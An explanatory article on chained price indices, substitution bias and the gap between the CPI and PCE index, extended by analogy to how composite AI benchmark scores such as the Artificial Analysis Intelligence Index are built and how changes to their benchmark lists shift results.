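# Chained price indices, substitution bias and composite AI benchmarks

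## How do the CPI and the PCE price index differ, and why ask the same of AI benchmarks?

A price index is a single number that measures how much prices overall have changed between two dates. The United States has two well-known indices of consumer prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the consumer price index (CPI), which the government uses to raise Social Security payments and tax brackets in step with prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses to define its 2 percent inflation goal. The two agencies share most of their price data, but CPI inflation has averaged 0.39 percentage points a year more than PCE inflation since 2000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's guide *Measuring the cost of living*.

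Part of that gap comes from how each agency accounts for shoppers switching between goods. When one good becomes more expensive relative to another, people tend to buy less of it and more of the other. An index that keeps using the old shopping list misses the switch, so it overstates the cost of maintaining the same standard of living. Economists call this error substitution bias. People who measure artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They average the scores of AI models over a list of tests, and the list changes as old tests stop being informative and new ones attract notice. Whether the economists' reasoning applies to those averages depends on the arithmetic, which is easiest to learn with prices.

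### Baskets, weights and relatives

Velde (2015), in *How do we measure inflation?*, traces the problem to a case from around 1700, when a fellow of All Souls College, Oxford, came into an income of £6 a year. The college's founder had ruled in the fifteenth century that any fellow with more than £5 a year must resign. The fellow asked William Fleetwood, a cleric who collected old prices, whether £6 was worth as much as £5 had been in 1440. Fleetwood answered using a basket, a list of goods in stated amounts. His contained wheat, beer and cloth. Prices of such goods had risen about sixfold, so £6 bought far less than £5 had in 1440.

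Fleetwood's calculation was easy because the prices of the goods he looked at had all risen by roughly the same factor. The ratio of an item's later price to its earlier price is its price relative, and when every relative is six, any average of them is six. When the relatives differ, the average depends on how much each one counts, so somebody has to choose weights. The natural weight for a good is its share of what people spend, but that share changes between the two dates. Étienne Laspeyres proposed using spending at the earlier date in 1871, and Hermann Paasche proposed using spending at the later date in 1874. The two formulas are named after them.

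Suppose a household buys only apples and grapes. Apples go from $1 to $2 a pound while grapes stay at $1, so the household shifts towards grapes.

| | Price | Pounds bought | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, earlier period | $1 | 10 | $10 | 50% |
| Grapes, earlier period | $1 | 10 | $10 | 50% |
| Apples, later period | $2 | 5 | $10 | 40% |
| Grapes, later period | $1 | 15 | $15 | 60% |

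A Laspeyres index prices the earlier basket at both dates. A Paasche index prices the later basket at both dates. A Fisher index, after the economist Irving Fisher, is the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. Write p for a price and q for a quantity, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later, and let Σ stand for a sum over all the goods:

Laspeyres: L = Σp₁q₀ ÷ Σp₀q₀

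Paasche: P = Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₁

Fisher: F = √(L × P)

The old basket, ten of each good, cost $20 and now costs $30, so L is 1.50. The new basket, five of the first good and fifteen of the second, costs $25 and would have cost $20 at the old prices, so P is 1.25. The Fisher index is √1.875, or about 1.37. The same two price relatives therefore give a price rise of 50, 25 or about 37 percent, depending on the index.

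The formulas have a second form that uses spending shares in place of quantities. Each term p₁q₀ equals p₀q₀ multiplied by the relative p₁/p₀, so dividing by total spending turns the Laspeyres index into an average of relatives. The same step, worked backwards from the later period, gives the Paasche index. With s₀ and s₁ for the shares in the two periods:

L = Σ s₀ × (p₁/p₀)

P = 1 ÷ Σ [s₁ ÷ (p₁/p₀)]

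For the fruit, L = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.50, and P = 1 ÷ (0.4 ÷ 2 + 0.6 ÷ 1) = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The Laspeyres index is a weighted arithmetic average of the price relatives, and the Paasche index is a weighted harmonic average. The share form is the more useful one for AI, where there are relatives and weights but no purchased quantities.

If the household had kept buying ten pounds of each fruit, both baskets would have been the same and all three indices would have been 1.50. The switch to grapes accounts for the difference between 1.50 and 1.25. Neither basket is more correct than the other, which is some reason to average them. A deeper reason is that the Fisher formula is a good approximation to the cost of living, meaning the money a consumer needs to stay exactly as well off as prices change. Velde explains that economists judge an index partly by how close it comes to this amount.

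The Fisher formula also splits a change in spending exactly into a price part and a quantity part. Swapping p and q in the formulas turns them into quantity indices. The household's Laspeyres quantity index is 1.00, because its new basket at old prices costs the same $20 as the old one. Its Paasche quantity index is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83, and its Fisher quantity index is 0.91. Multiplying the Fisher price index by the Fisher quantity index (1.37 × 0.91) gives 1.25, which is exactly the growth in spending from $20 to $25 if the indices aren't rounded. Multiplying the two Laspeyres indices gives 1.50, which is too high. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods* (2023), a chapter of the agency's handbook, makes the same point with an example using apples and oranges. This property is valuable to an agency whose main job is to separate real growth from inflation.

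### Multiplying links into a chain

To cover more than two periods, a chained index computes a link between each period and the next, with new weights each time, and multiplies the links together. The Cleveland Fed's *PCE Price Index Details* starts the index at 100, applies the first period's growth, then applies the second period's growth to the result, and so on.

Suppose that in a third period grapes also rise to $2, and the household returns to ten pounds of each fruit. The basket of five and fifteen cost $25 in the second period and now costs $40, which gives a Laspeyres link of 1.60. The basket of ten and ten would have cost $30 at the second period's prices and now costs $40, which gives a Paasche link of 1.33. The Fisher link is about 1.46, so the chain runs 100, 137, 200. The final value of 200 is correct because every price has doubled since the first period.

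Chaining alone does not guarantee that an index doubles when every price doubles. Multiplying the two Laspeyres links gives 1.50 × 1.60 = 2.40, an increase of 140 percent, even though every price has only doubled. Each link gives too much weight to whichever fruit is about to become more expensive, and the chain compounds the excess. Averaging the two baskets within each link corrects the error here, but over longer and more volatile sequences even a Fisher chain can give the wrong result.

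### How the BLS compiles the CPI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the CPI in two stages. It divides the country into 32 areas and consumer spending into 243 basic items, and first computes a separate index for each of the 7,776 combinations, such as electricity in the Philadelphia area. It then averages these basic indices into the published totals. The CPI is often described as "a fixed-weight Laspeyres index", which is a useful simplification, but *Consumer Price Index*, the BLS handbook page on the calculation, shows that it is wrong in two places.

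At the first stage, BLS has used a weighted geometric mean of price relatives for most categories since January 1999. It raises each relative to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If apples and grapes were two varieties within one category, the answer would be 2 to the power 0.5, times 1 to the power 0.5, or 1.41. This is lower than the Laspeyres 1.50 because the geometric mean allows for some switching. It is exactly right for a buyer who always splits spending in the same proportions, and who would therefore halve purchases of a fruit that doubled in price. BLS keeps a Laspeyres formula for a limited number of categories, among them electricity, piped gas, water, prescription drugs, and physicians' and hospital services. Households can't easily shop around for most of these.

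At the second stage BLS uses a Laspeyres-type formula, which keeps the basket fixed for a while. According to the handbook, this calculation assumes no substitution between items. So the CPI allows for a shopper who switches from one lettuce to another, but within a given year it does not allow for one who switches from beef to chicken if BLS counts them as separate items. The Bureau of Economic Analysis makes the same distinction when discussing its own figures. It warns against confusing shifts across broad categories, such as from new cars to used cars, with shifts within a category, such as from Coke to Pepsi.

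The CPI's "fixed" basket is updated periodically, but it lags behind current spending. Velde gives the practical reason: one observer in a shop can record the price of apples, but it takes many to record how many apples everybody bought. BLS gets its quantities from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys, in which households report their spending, and the results take time. BLS replaced the CPI's weights about every ten years before 2002, and every two years from 2002. Since 2023 it has replaced them each January with weights based on spending two years earlier, starting with 2021 spending. Older accounts that give a two-year cycle, including Velde's, are out of date. Counted from the middle of the survey year, the weights are about a year and a half old when they enter the index and two and a half years old when they leave it.

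When new weights come in, BLS does not restart the index. It takes the level already reached in a "pivot" month, usually December, and multiplies it by the change in the cost of the new basket since then:

Index now = index at pivot × (Σ p_now q_survey ÷ Σ p_pivot q_survey)

The quantities come from a year that precedes both sets of prices, so BLS calls the formula a "modified" Laspeyres. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* gives Canada's equivalent a more exact name, a Lowe index, after Joseph Lowe, who argued in 1823 for weighting goods by their importance. The CPI is therefore also a chain of sorts, with links a year long. The CPI and the PCE index differ mainly in how old their weights are and in whether they use the later basket.

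When a price collector can no longer find an item, they pick the closest replacement, and a BLS analyst handles the change in one of three ways. If the two items are essentially the same, the analyst compares their prices directly. If they differ in quality and the difference can be valued, the analyst adjusts the old price by that amount before comparing. Otherwise, BLS assumes that the missing item's price moved like those of comparable items and starts tracking the new item from its current price. All three methods are meant to keep a change of product from being mistaken for a change of price. Anyone who replaces one AI benchmark with another will need similar methods.

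BLS also publishes a version of the CPI that follows spending more closely, the Chained CPI for All Urban Consumers. It links months with a Törnqvist formula, a geometric mean of price relatives, each weighted by the item's average share of spending in the two periods. In the fruit example, apples get a weight of 45 percent and the index is 2 to the power 0.45, or 1.37, almost the same as Fisher's. This accuracy depends on monthly spending figures that arrive late, so BLS issues an initial estimate and finalizes it roughly ten to twelve months later.

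### How the BEA compiles the PCE index

BEA's PCE price index began as a by-product of measuring national output and consumption. To convert dollars spent into real quantities, the agency has to remove inflation, so it needs a price index for each part of the national accounts. Until 1996 it used fixed weights. Since then it has used the chained Fisher formula, which takes its weights from two adjacent periods. The change in prices from 2014 to 2015, for example, is based on quantities from both years. BEA computes quarterly links the same way from adjacent quarters and fits them to the annual figures. The Cleveland Fed describes the weights in the PCE index as updated monthly.

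Most of the prices in the PCE index come from the CPI. BEA weights them differently, drawing largely on surveys of businesses, and revises the index after publication. A yearly update normally covers the five most recent years, and larger updates go back further. BLS never revises the published CPI, except for seasonal adjustments. Velde connects this with the CPI's legal role, since pensions, private contracts and inflation-linked Treasury bonds all depend on it, and revisions could require recalculating past payments.

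Revising an index has its own risks. By late June 2026, BEA had announced new methods for three components of the PCE index (software, portfolio management and legal services), which would take effect on September 30 and also change past figures. 龙 reports in *美国要改“统计方法”了！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Goldman Sachs estimated the changes would lower core inflation, which excludes food and energy, by 0.2 percentage points for the year to May. The article also reports a complaint from the bank UBS that BEA had chosen to fix series that were pushing the index up and had left alone other doubtful series that were not. UBS's inference about motive is debatable, but UBS is right that correcting only the errors on one side moves the total, even when each correction is sound.

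A chained index is also harder to break down and explain than one with a fixed basket. Because the weights keep changing, the inflation-adjusted dollar amounts for the parts of the economy don't add up to the amount for the whole, and BEA has to print a residual line for the difference.

### Four sources of the gap

The formula explains only part of the difference between the CPI and the PCE index. McCully, Moyer and Stewart (2007), in *A Reconciliation between the Consumer Price Index and the Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a joint study by staff of the two agencies, name four sources, which they call the formula, weight, scope and other effects. They tested this breakdown on the period from early 2002 to mid-2007, when the CPI rose 2.9 percent a year and the PCE index 2.5 percent.

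The formula effect is the difference between a lagged Laspeyres-type index and a chained Fisher index computed from the same data, and it accounted for a little under half of the gap. The weight effect arises where both indices cover an item but give it different weights. Housing is the main example. By Velde's figures, rent of shelter made up 32.8 percent of the CPI and 15.4 percent of the PCE index in September 2015. McCully and colleagues point out that the two agencies' estimates of spending on shelter are similar. Shelter has a larger share of the CPI because households report less of their other spending to the CPI's survey than businesses report selling, and because the PCE index covers more kinds of spending.

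Scope means what the basket includes. The CPI covers what urban households pay out of their own pockets. The PCE index also includes what others pay on their behalf, mainly through employers' health insurance and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid. As a result, hospitals and nursing homes make up 9.3 percent of the PCE index but only 2.2 percent of the CPI. Over the years in the joint study, differences in weights raised the CPI by 0.66 percentage points a year relative to the PCE index and differences in scope lowered it by 0.53, so these two large effects nearly cancelled. The fourth category, "other", had a small effect. It covers differences in seasonal adjustment and the few items, such as air fares, for which BEA uses its own price series.

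McCully and colleagues caution that no such breakdown is unique, because the size of each effect depends on the order in which one removes them. Still, the list helps prevent the mistake of attributing any gap between the indices to their formulas. In March 2026, Treasury & Risk's *Tame CPI Still Spells Trouble for Fed* (2026) reported that PCE inflation was outpacing CPI inflation, an unusual reversal. Continuum Economics' *Slicing and dicing US inflation* gave mid-year figures of 3.3 percent for core PCE inflation and 2.6 percent for core CPI inflation. The difference in formulas normally pushes the CPI above the PCE index, so it is unlikely to explain a gap with the opposite sign.

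Differences between the baskets better explain the gap between the two indices. Continuum Economics notes that computer software and accessories make up 1.2 percent of the core PCE index but only 0.035 percent of the core CPI, and software prices had jumped. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculated that this category produced over half of a recent rise in the PCE index for core goods, and suspected that part of the jump was measurement error. One reason is that the PCE index used a price series made for the CPI, and gave it a far larger weight, even though the two categories cover different products. The CPI's category includes flash drives and blank media, while BEA's contains no physical accessories.

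### The question for AI

A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score AI models, usually from 0 to 100 percent. One benchmark may consist of mathematics problems and another of software bugs to fix. No benchmark covers everything a model can do, so several organisations publish composites, which combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. A composite has the same parts as a price index. The list of benchmarks is its basket, each benchmark has a weight, and dividing a later score by an earlier one gives a score relative. If the best model's score on a benchmark rises from 30 to 60 percent, the relative is 2, as it was for apples.

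Baskets of benchmarks also go out of date because scores, unlike grocery prices, can't rise above 100. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Further improvement in the models then barely changes their scores. Evaluators have a reason to drop a saturated benchmark or cut its weight, and developers have a reason to report their results on a different one, which may be harder or easier.

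If evaluators or developers turn to easier tests, a composite that keeps its old list will miss the move, much as the Laspeyres index misses the switch to grapes. This resemblance is not enough to show that the composite understates AI progress, or that a chained or linked score would correct it. Shoppers move towards what has become cheap in order to get more for their money, so economists know the direction of the error in a fixed-basket price index and have a standard, the cost of living, to measure it against. An evaluator who picks an easier test has not made any model more capable, and it is far from obvious what the standard for a composite of AI benchmarks would be.

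## Why does a fixed basket mismeasure change, and by how much?

The standard for judging the CPI is the cost of living, which the Russian economist A. A. Konüs defined exactly in 1924. His true cost-of-living index is the least a buyer must spend to reach a given standard of living at the new prices, divided by the least the same buyer had to spend to reach it at the old prices. Nobody can observe this ratio directly, because it depends on what people would have bought in situations that never arose. But economists can still prove whether a fixed-basket index is above or below it, and estimate by how much.

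### The least spending that keeps a buyer equally well off

Write u for a standard of living and C(u, p) for the least spending that reaches it at prices p. Then:

Konüs index = C(u, p₁) ÷ C(u, p₀)

Calculating this for the household that buys apples and grapes requires knowing its tastes. Economists describe tastes with a utility function, a rule that gives every basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets the buyer prefers. With a for pounds of apples and g for pounds of grapes, the following invented rule fits what the household did in both periods:

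u = √[(a² + 10ag + g²) ÷ 3]

Someone with these tastes who has $20 buys ten pounds of each fruit when both are $1 a pound. If apples rise to $2 and the person has $25, they buy five pounds of apples and fifteen of grapes. The first basket scores 20 and the second about 18.3, so the person is worse off. At the new prices, the cheapest basket that scores 20 has about 5.5 pounds of apples and 16.4 pounds of grapes, and costs $27.39. Dividing that by the original $20 gives a Konüs index of 1.37.

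The Laspeyres index of 1.50 implies that the household needs $30. With $30 it could buy its old basket again, but it would do better to buy six pounds of apples and eighteen of grapes, which scores almost 22. A pension that rose with the Laspeyres index would therefore make the pensioner better off, although it was meant only to maintain their standard of living.

*The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) shows that the argument holds for any tastes. Once relative prices have changed, the old basket may no longer be the cheapest way to reach the old standard of living, so its cost at the new prices is at least as high as the least cost of reaching that standard. The Laspeyres index and the Konüs index for the old standard of living both divide by the same old spending, so the Laspeyres index is an upper bound on the Konüs index. The Paasche index divides by the cost of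 the new basket at the old prices. That cost is at least as high as the least cost of reaching the new standard of living at those prices, and probably higher, so the Paasche index is a lower bound on the Konüs index for the new standard. The Laspeyres index is exactly right only for a buyer who would never swap one good for another when prices change.

The Laspeyres bound applies at the old standard of living and the Paasche bound at the new one, so they may not bound the same Konüs index. Konüs proved that at some standard between the two, the index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche. If tastes are homothetic, the index is the same at every standard of living, so it must lie between the Paasche and Laspeyres indices. Homothetic means that rich and poor households with the same tastes divide their spending in the same proportions when they face the same prices.

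### Why Diewert called the Fisher index superlative

These bounds make an average of the two indices a sensible guess. In 1976 Diewert gave a stronger reason for choosing the Fisher index by showing that it is "superlative", a term he borrowed from Irving Fisher. An index is superlative if it exactly equals the Konüs index for a flexible family of tastes. A family is flexible if, around any chosen basket, it can match both how much a buyer values each good and how those valuations change as the basket changes. The second condition matters because those changes determine how readily the buyer substitutes one good for another.

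The proof for the Fisher index is short. Let c(p) be the least cost of one unit of the standard of living at prices p, and suppose that its square is a sum of products of prices, each with a coefficient b that reflects the buyer's tastes:

c(p)² = Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢₖ pᵢ pₖ, where bᵢₖ = bₖᵢ

For the fruit, this is (10 × apple price × grape price − apple price² − grape price²) ÷ 8, which equals 1 in the earlier period and 1.875 in the later one. A standard result called Shephard's lemma then gives the cheapest basket: the quantity of each good equals the rate at which the least cost rises with that good's price. Putting these quantities into the two formulas gives

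L = M ÷ c(p₀)²

P = c(p₁)² ÷ M

Here M is the same double sum, except that each term multiplies a new price by an old one. For the fruit, M is 1.5. Multiplying L by P cancels M, so the Fisher index, √(L × P), equals c(p₁) ÷ c(p₀), which is the Konüs index.

This cancellation makes the result useful because nobody has to know the coefficients, of which the CPI's 243 items would need 29,646. Diewert points out that the Fisher index is exact both for buyers who never substitute and for buyers who see the goods as perfect substitutes. Other formulas are also superlative, including the Törnqvist formula used in the Chained CPI, and they give nearly the same result as Fisher's when prices and quantities have not changed much.

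The result assumes that buyers always choose the cheapest basket for their standard of living, and that their tastes are homothetic and stay the same between the two dates. None of these assumptions is strictly true. Homothetic tastes would make spending on every good grow in proportion to income, which Diewert acknowledges is contrary to the evidence. He also warns about stockpiling, because a household that stocks up during a sale buys more that week without eating more. He defends the assumption of cost-minimising buyers only modestly, arguing that people do buy more of a product when its price falls a lot and that the theory formalises this behaviour.

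The assumption of stable tastes is harder to defend when the dates being compared are further apart. Triplett, in *Economic Theory and BEA's Alternative Quantity and Price Indexes*, argues that over very long intervals the economy, customs and how people live change too much for a fixed standard of living to have a clear meaning. Refining the formula cannot remove that uncertainty. Even over short intervals, a household may buy more grapes because it has come to like them more, which is not evidence that it has found a cheaper way to live equally well.

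### The Bortkiewicz identity

An arithmetic identity named after the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz gives the exact gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices without any of these assumptions.

Write r for a good's price relative, p₁/p₀, and x for its quantity relative, q₁/q₀. The Laspeyres price index L is the average of r with the old spending shares s₀ as weights. The Laspeyres quantity index, Lq, is the average of x with the same weights. The growth of total spending, V, is the average of the products, Σ s₀rx. A covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, so

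cov(r, x) = V − L × Lq

Spending growth also equals P × Lq, because

Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀ = (Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₁) × (Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀)

Substituting P × Lq for V, and then dividing by L × Lq, gives the identity:

P ÷ L = 1 + cov(r, x) ÷ (L × Lq)

For the fruit, the price relatives are 2 and 1, the quantity relatives are 0.5 and 1.5, and the old shares are one half each. Spending grows by a factor of 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.25. L is 1.50 and Lq is 1.00, so the covariance is 1.25 − 1.50 × 1.00 = −0.25. The identity gives P ÷ L = 1 − 0.25 ÷ 1.50 = 0.833, which matches the direct calculation, 1.25 ÷ 1.50.

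If every price rises by the same factor, the price relatives do not vary, the covariance is zero, and the two indices agree no matter what people buy. Inflation therefore creates no substitution bias, however high it is, unless relative prices change. The two indices also agree if all quantities change by the same factor, or if the changes in quantities are unrelated to the changes in prices.

The identity does not determine the sign of the gap. For consumer goods it is usually negative, because buyers move away from goods that have become more expensive. But suppose a craze for apples had pushed their price to $2 while the household increased its apple purchases from ten pounds to fifteen and cut its grapes to five. The covariance would be +0.25 and the Paasche index 1.75, above the Laspeyres index of 1.50. The same arithmetic applies to any set of relatives and weights, including AI benchmark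 scores, but predicting the covariance's sign requires a theory of behaviour.

Dividing the covariance into its parts shows what determines the size of the gap:

P ÷ L − 1 = correlation of r and x × (spread of r ÷ L) × (spread of x ÷ Lq)

The spreads are standard deviations, which measure how far the relatives typically are from their average. For the fruit, the spreads are one third and one half of their respective averages, and the correlation is −1, so the gap is 17 percent. If both spreads were 5 percent and the correlation were −0.5, the gap would be only an eighth of a percentage point, and the Fisher index would lie about half that distance below the Laspeyres index. Because the two spreads are multiplied together, the gap becomes four times as large when relative price changes double and the response of quantities doubles too.

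An old basket mismeasures change more than a recent one because relative prices have had more time to move apart and buyers have had more time to respond. Velde adds that the errors tend to cancel when a price swings up and down by similar amounts, but an old basket keeps giving the wrong weight to a price that rises or falls for years.

### Estimates of substitution bias

To isolate the effect of the formula, McCully and colleagues recalculated the PCE index from the same prices and quantities with a Laspeyres formula, using weights as old as the CPI's. From early 2002 to mid-2007, this fixed-weight version rose 0.17 percentage points a year faster than the published index. That difference is the part of the 0.4-point gap between the CPI and the PCE index that comes from the formula.

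Computers and software contributed 0.04 of the 0.17 points, more than any other category the study lists. They are a small part of spending, but their prices fell steadily. Gasoline contributed 0.03 points on average, with large swings. The formula effect reached an annual rate of 0.53 points in the third quarter of 2005, when fuel prices jumped, and changed sign in the last quarter of 2006. Velde's breakdown for the longer period from 2002 to 2015 again gives 0.17 points for the formula, out of a total gap of 0.29.

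Other methods and periods give larger estimates. McCully and colleagues also compared the CPI with the Chained CPI, which uses the same basic price indices and household survey, and found a difference of 0.33 percentage points a year over the four years to the end of 2005. This comparison in effect estimates the formula effect last instead of first, using the CPI's weights instead of the PCE's.

Two earlier studies summarised by McCully and colleagues also disagree about the size of the formula effect. In *An Examination of the Difference Between the CPI and the PCE Deflator*, Fixler and Jaditz attributed 0.86 points to the formula over the five and a quarter years from early 1992, or about 0.16 a year. They concluded that the difference between the two indices came from many small effects, with no single cause. A follow-up by Johnson found a formula effect of 1.82 points over the four years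 to the end of 2001, or about 0.45 a year.

The best-known estimate comes from a panel of economists, chaired by Michael Boskin, that the US Senate Finance Committee appointed to examine the CPI. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) put the CPI's total overstatement at 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an error of that size would raise benefits and lower taxes enough to add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006.

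| Source of bias | Points a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between item categories | 0.15 | Fixed-weight index against a Törnqvist index, 1988 to 1995 |
| Substitution within categories | 0.25 | Arithmetic against geometric averages, June 1992 to December 1994, less the effect of corrections already under way |
| New products and better quality | 0.60 | Judgements for each category, drawing on published studies |
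| New, cheaper shops | 0.10 | Prices in shops entering and leaving the sample, scaled to 40 percent of the index |
| Total | 1.10 | |

Substitution in the strict sense accounts for 0.40 of the 1.1 points, and a better formula can remove that part. A better formula does much less to correct the largest bias, which comes from new and improved products. The commission had to assess that bias category by category, and put it at zero for tobacco, for example, and at 2 points a year for entertainment goods. These estimates depend far more on judgement than the substitution estimates do.

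The commission's table no longer describes the current CPI, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made seven changes to its methods between December 1996 and June 1999. The move to geometric means in 1999 accounted for much of the substitution within categories. For substitution between categories, the best evidence is now the gap between the ordinary CPI for all urban consumers and its chained version, which BLS introduced in 2002. Both use the same basic indices, so the gap comes from the upper-level formula and the age of the weights.

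The Economic Report of the President's *Changes in consumer price indexes, 1984–2025* (2026) gives both the ordinary CPI and the Chained CPI from 2000. Its 2025 figure for the Chained CPI was provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finalised it at 2.6 percent on November 10, 2026, compared with 2.7 percent for the ordinary CPI. The averages below use the final figure.

| Years (December to December) | CPI, average % | Chained CPI, average % | Gap, points a year |
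|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 0.30 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| 2020–2025 | 3.98 | 3.75 | 0.23 |

Over all 26 years the gap averages 0.28 points a year, nearly twice the commission's estimate of 0.15. Most estimates at the time were between 0.2 and 0.25, but the commission cautiously adopted lower, unpublished results that BLS had just produced. The gap is small compared with most years' inflation, but it accumulates. From the end of 1999 to December 2025, the ordinary CPI rose about 7 percent relative to the chained index.

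BLS has updated the CPI's weights every year since 2023, which should narrow the gap. The gap fell from 0.5 percentage points in 2023 to 0.3 in 2024 and 0.1 in 2025, but the published rates are rounded to a tenth of a point, and three years are too few to establish a trend.

In 2008 and 2020 the Chained CPI rose 0.1 points more than the ordinary CPI. Rounding could account for much of a difference this small, but the Bortkiewicz identity suggests a reason for the reversal in 2020. Gasoline prices fell 15 percent that year and food prices rose 3.9 percent. The pandemic kept people at home, so they used less fuel even though it was cheaper and ate more groceries even though food cost more. Prices and quantities moved in the same direction, as in the apple craze, so a fixed basket would have understated the price rise. The theory of the cost-of-living index assumes no such change in how people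 live.

### Output at fixed prices

National accountants have the same problem in reverse, because they hold prices constant to measure how much the quantity of goods has grown. A Laspeyres quantity index values both periods' output at the old prices. Output often grows fastest for goods that have become cheaper, and the old prices give those goods too much weight.

Computers are the standard case. Triplett notes that their prices had fallen extremely fast for decades while their share of investment spending rose dramatically. Consider an economy that makes computers and one other good:

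| | Old price | Old quantity | New price | New quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | $1,000 | 10 | $500 | 30 |
| Other goods | $1 | 90,000 | $1 | 91,800 |

At the old prices, output rises 22 percent, from $100,000 to $121,800. At the new prices, it rises 12 percent, from $95,000 to $106,800. The Fisher quantity index gives 17 percent. At the old prices, each extra computer counts as $1,000 of output, although buyers now pay only $500.

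A fixed set of prices also makes measured growth depend on the choice of base year. Moving the base in this example from the first period to the second would cut measured growth from 22 percent to 12 percent, with no new information about the economy. In any series that uses one year's prices throughout, growth tends to look too fast after the base year and too slow before it, and the distortion increases with distance from that year.

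BEA used fixed weights of this kind to measure gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. In April 1992 it also began publishing two alternative measures based on the Fisher formula. One was a chain with new weights every year, and the other took its weights from the benchmark years, for which BEA has its most detailed data. Triplett recommends the chain for comparing consecutive years. For longer intervals, Triplett recommends direct comparisons that use weights from only the first and last years. In 1996 BEA adopted chained Fisher indices throughout the national accounts so that the weights would reflect falling computer prices each year.

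The price error and the quantity error have the same origin but opposite effects on measured progress. In the computer example, spending grows by 6.8 percent, while a Laspeyres price index, which holds the old quantities fixed, falls by 5 percent. Adjusting spending by this index gives real growth of 12 percent, which is too low because the index understates the fall in the cost of living. Measuring quantities at the old prices instead gives growth of 22 percent, which is too high.

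A fixed basket can therefore make progress look too slow or too fast, depending on whether it measures prices or quantities. An AI composite that keeps its old weights could err in either direction for the same reason, and a benchmark score is not obviously a price or a quantity.

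## How are composite AI scores built, and what happens when their benchmarks change?

The testing company Artificial Analysis compiles the Intelligence Index, one of the most widely followed composites. It runs every benchmark itself, under the same conditions for each model, so a developer can't raise its score by reporting only its best results. But Artificial Analysis changed the basket of benchmarks five times in 2026, which shifted the published scores of unchanged models.

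### The current basket

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories. The best scores below date from October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Business projects with many linked tasks | 15% | 1812 (Elo rating) |
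| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% | 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes good enough for a project to accept | 15% | 46% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex work through a computer's command line | 10% | 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks on the command line | 15% | 63% |
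| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalling facts without making them up | 15% | 48 (own scale) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level academic questions | 10% | 68% |

The index is a weighted average. With w for a benchmark's weight:

Index = Σ w × score

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58 points. It scored 59 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61 percent on CritPt, so the science category contributed 0.15 × 59 + 0.10 × 61, or about 15 of its 58 points.

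The four categories have equal weights, so the total is the simple average of the category scores. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4. They average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The two figures won't always agree so closely, partly because Artificial Analysis freezes one of the inputs when it adds a model.

That input is the AA-Briefcase score, which is an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the results determine the models' ratings, as game results do in chess. To make the rating comparable with the other scores, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The top rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which adds 9.8 points to the model's index score.

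Artificial Analysis chose the 500 and the 2,000, and says it may update them as models improve. If it divided by 3,000 instead, the same rating would be worth only 6.6 points. AA-Omniscience is also converted before it enters the index, as two separate scores, with 10 percent of the weight on accuracy and 5 percent on avoiding false answers.

### Five new baskets in ten months

| Version (2026) | Out | In |
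|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1, June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, GDPval-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, GDPval-AA v2 |
| 4.2, September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0, October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 hard subset |

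The main reason for the changes in January was saturation, which occurs when scores are so high that a test has little room left to register improvement. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, AIME 2025 tests competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests competition programming. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1 percent on MMLU-Pro and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 96.9 percent on AIME 2025.

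The replacement benchmarks left models plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.2 had the best result on CritPt, with 11.6 percent. If each benchmark counted for a tenth of the index, replacing AIME 2025 with CritPt would alone lower GPT-5.2's total by 8.5 points. The new tests also measured different skills. GDPval-AA, for example, requires models to produce finished documents, slides and spreadsheets like those professionals make.

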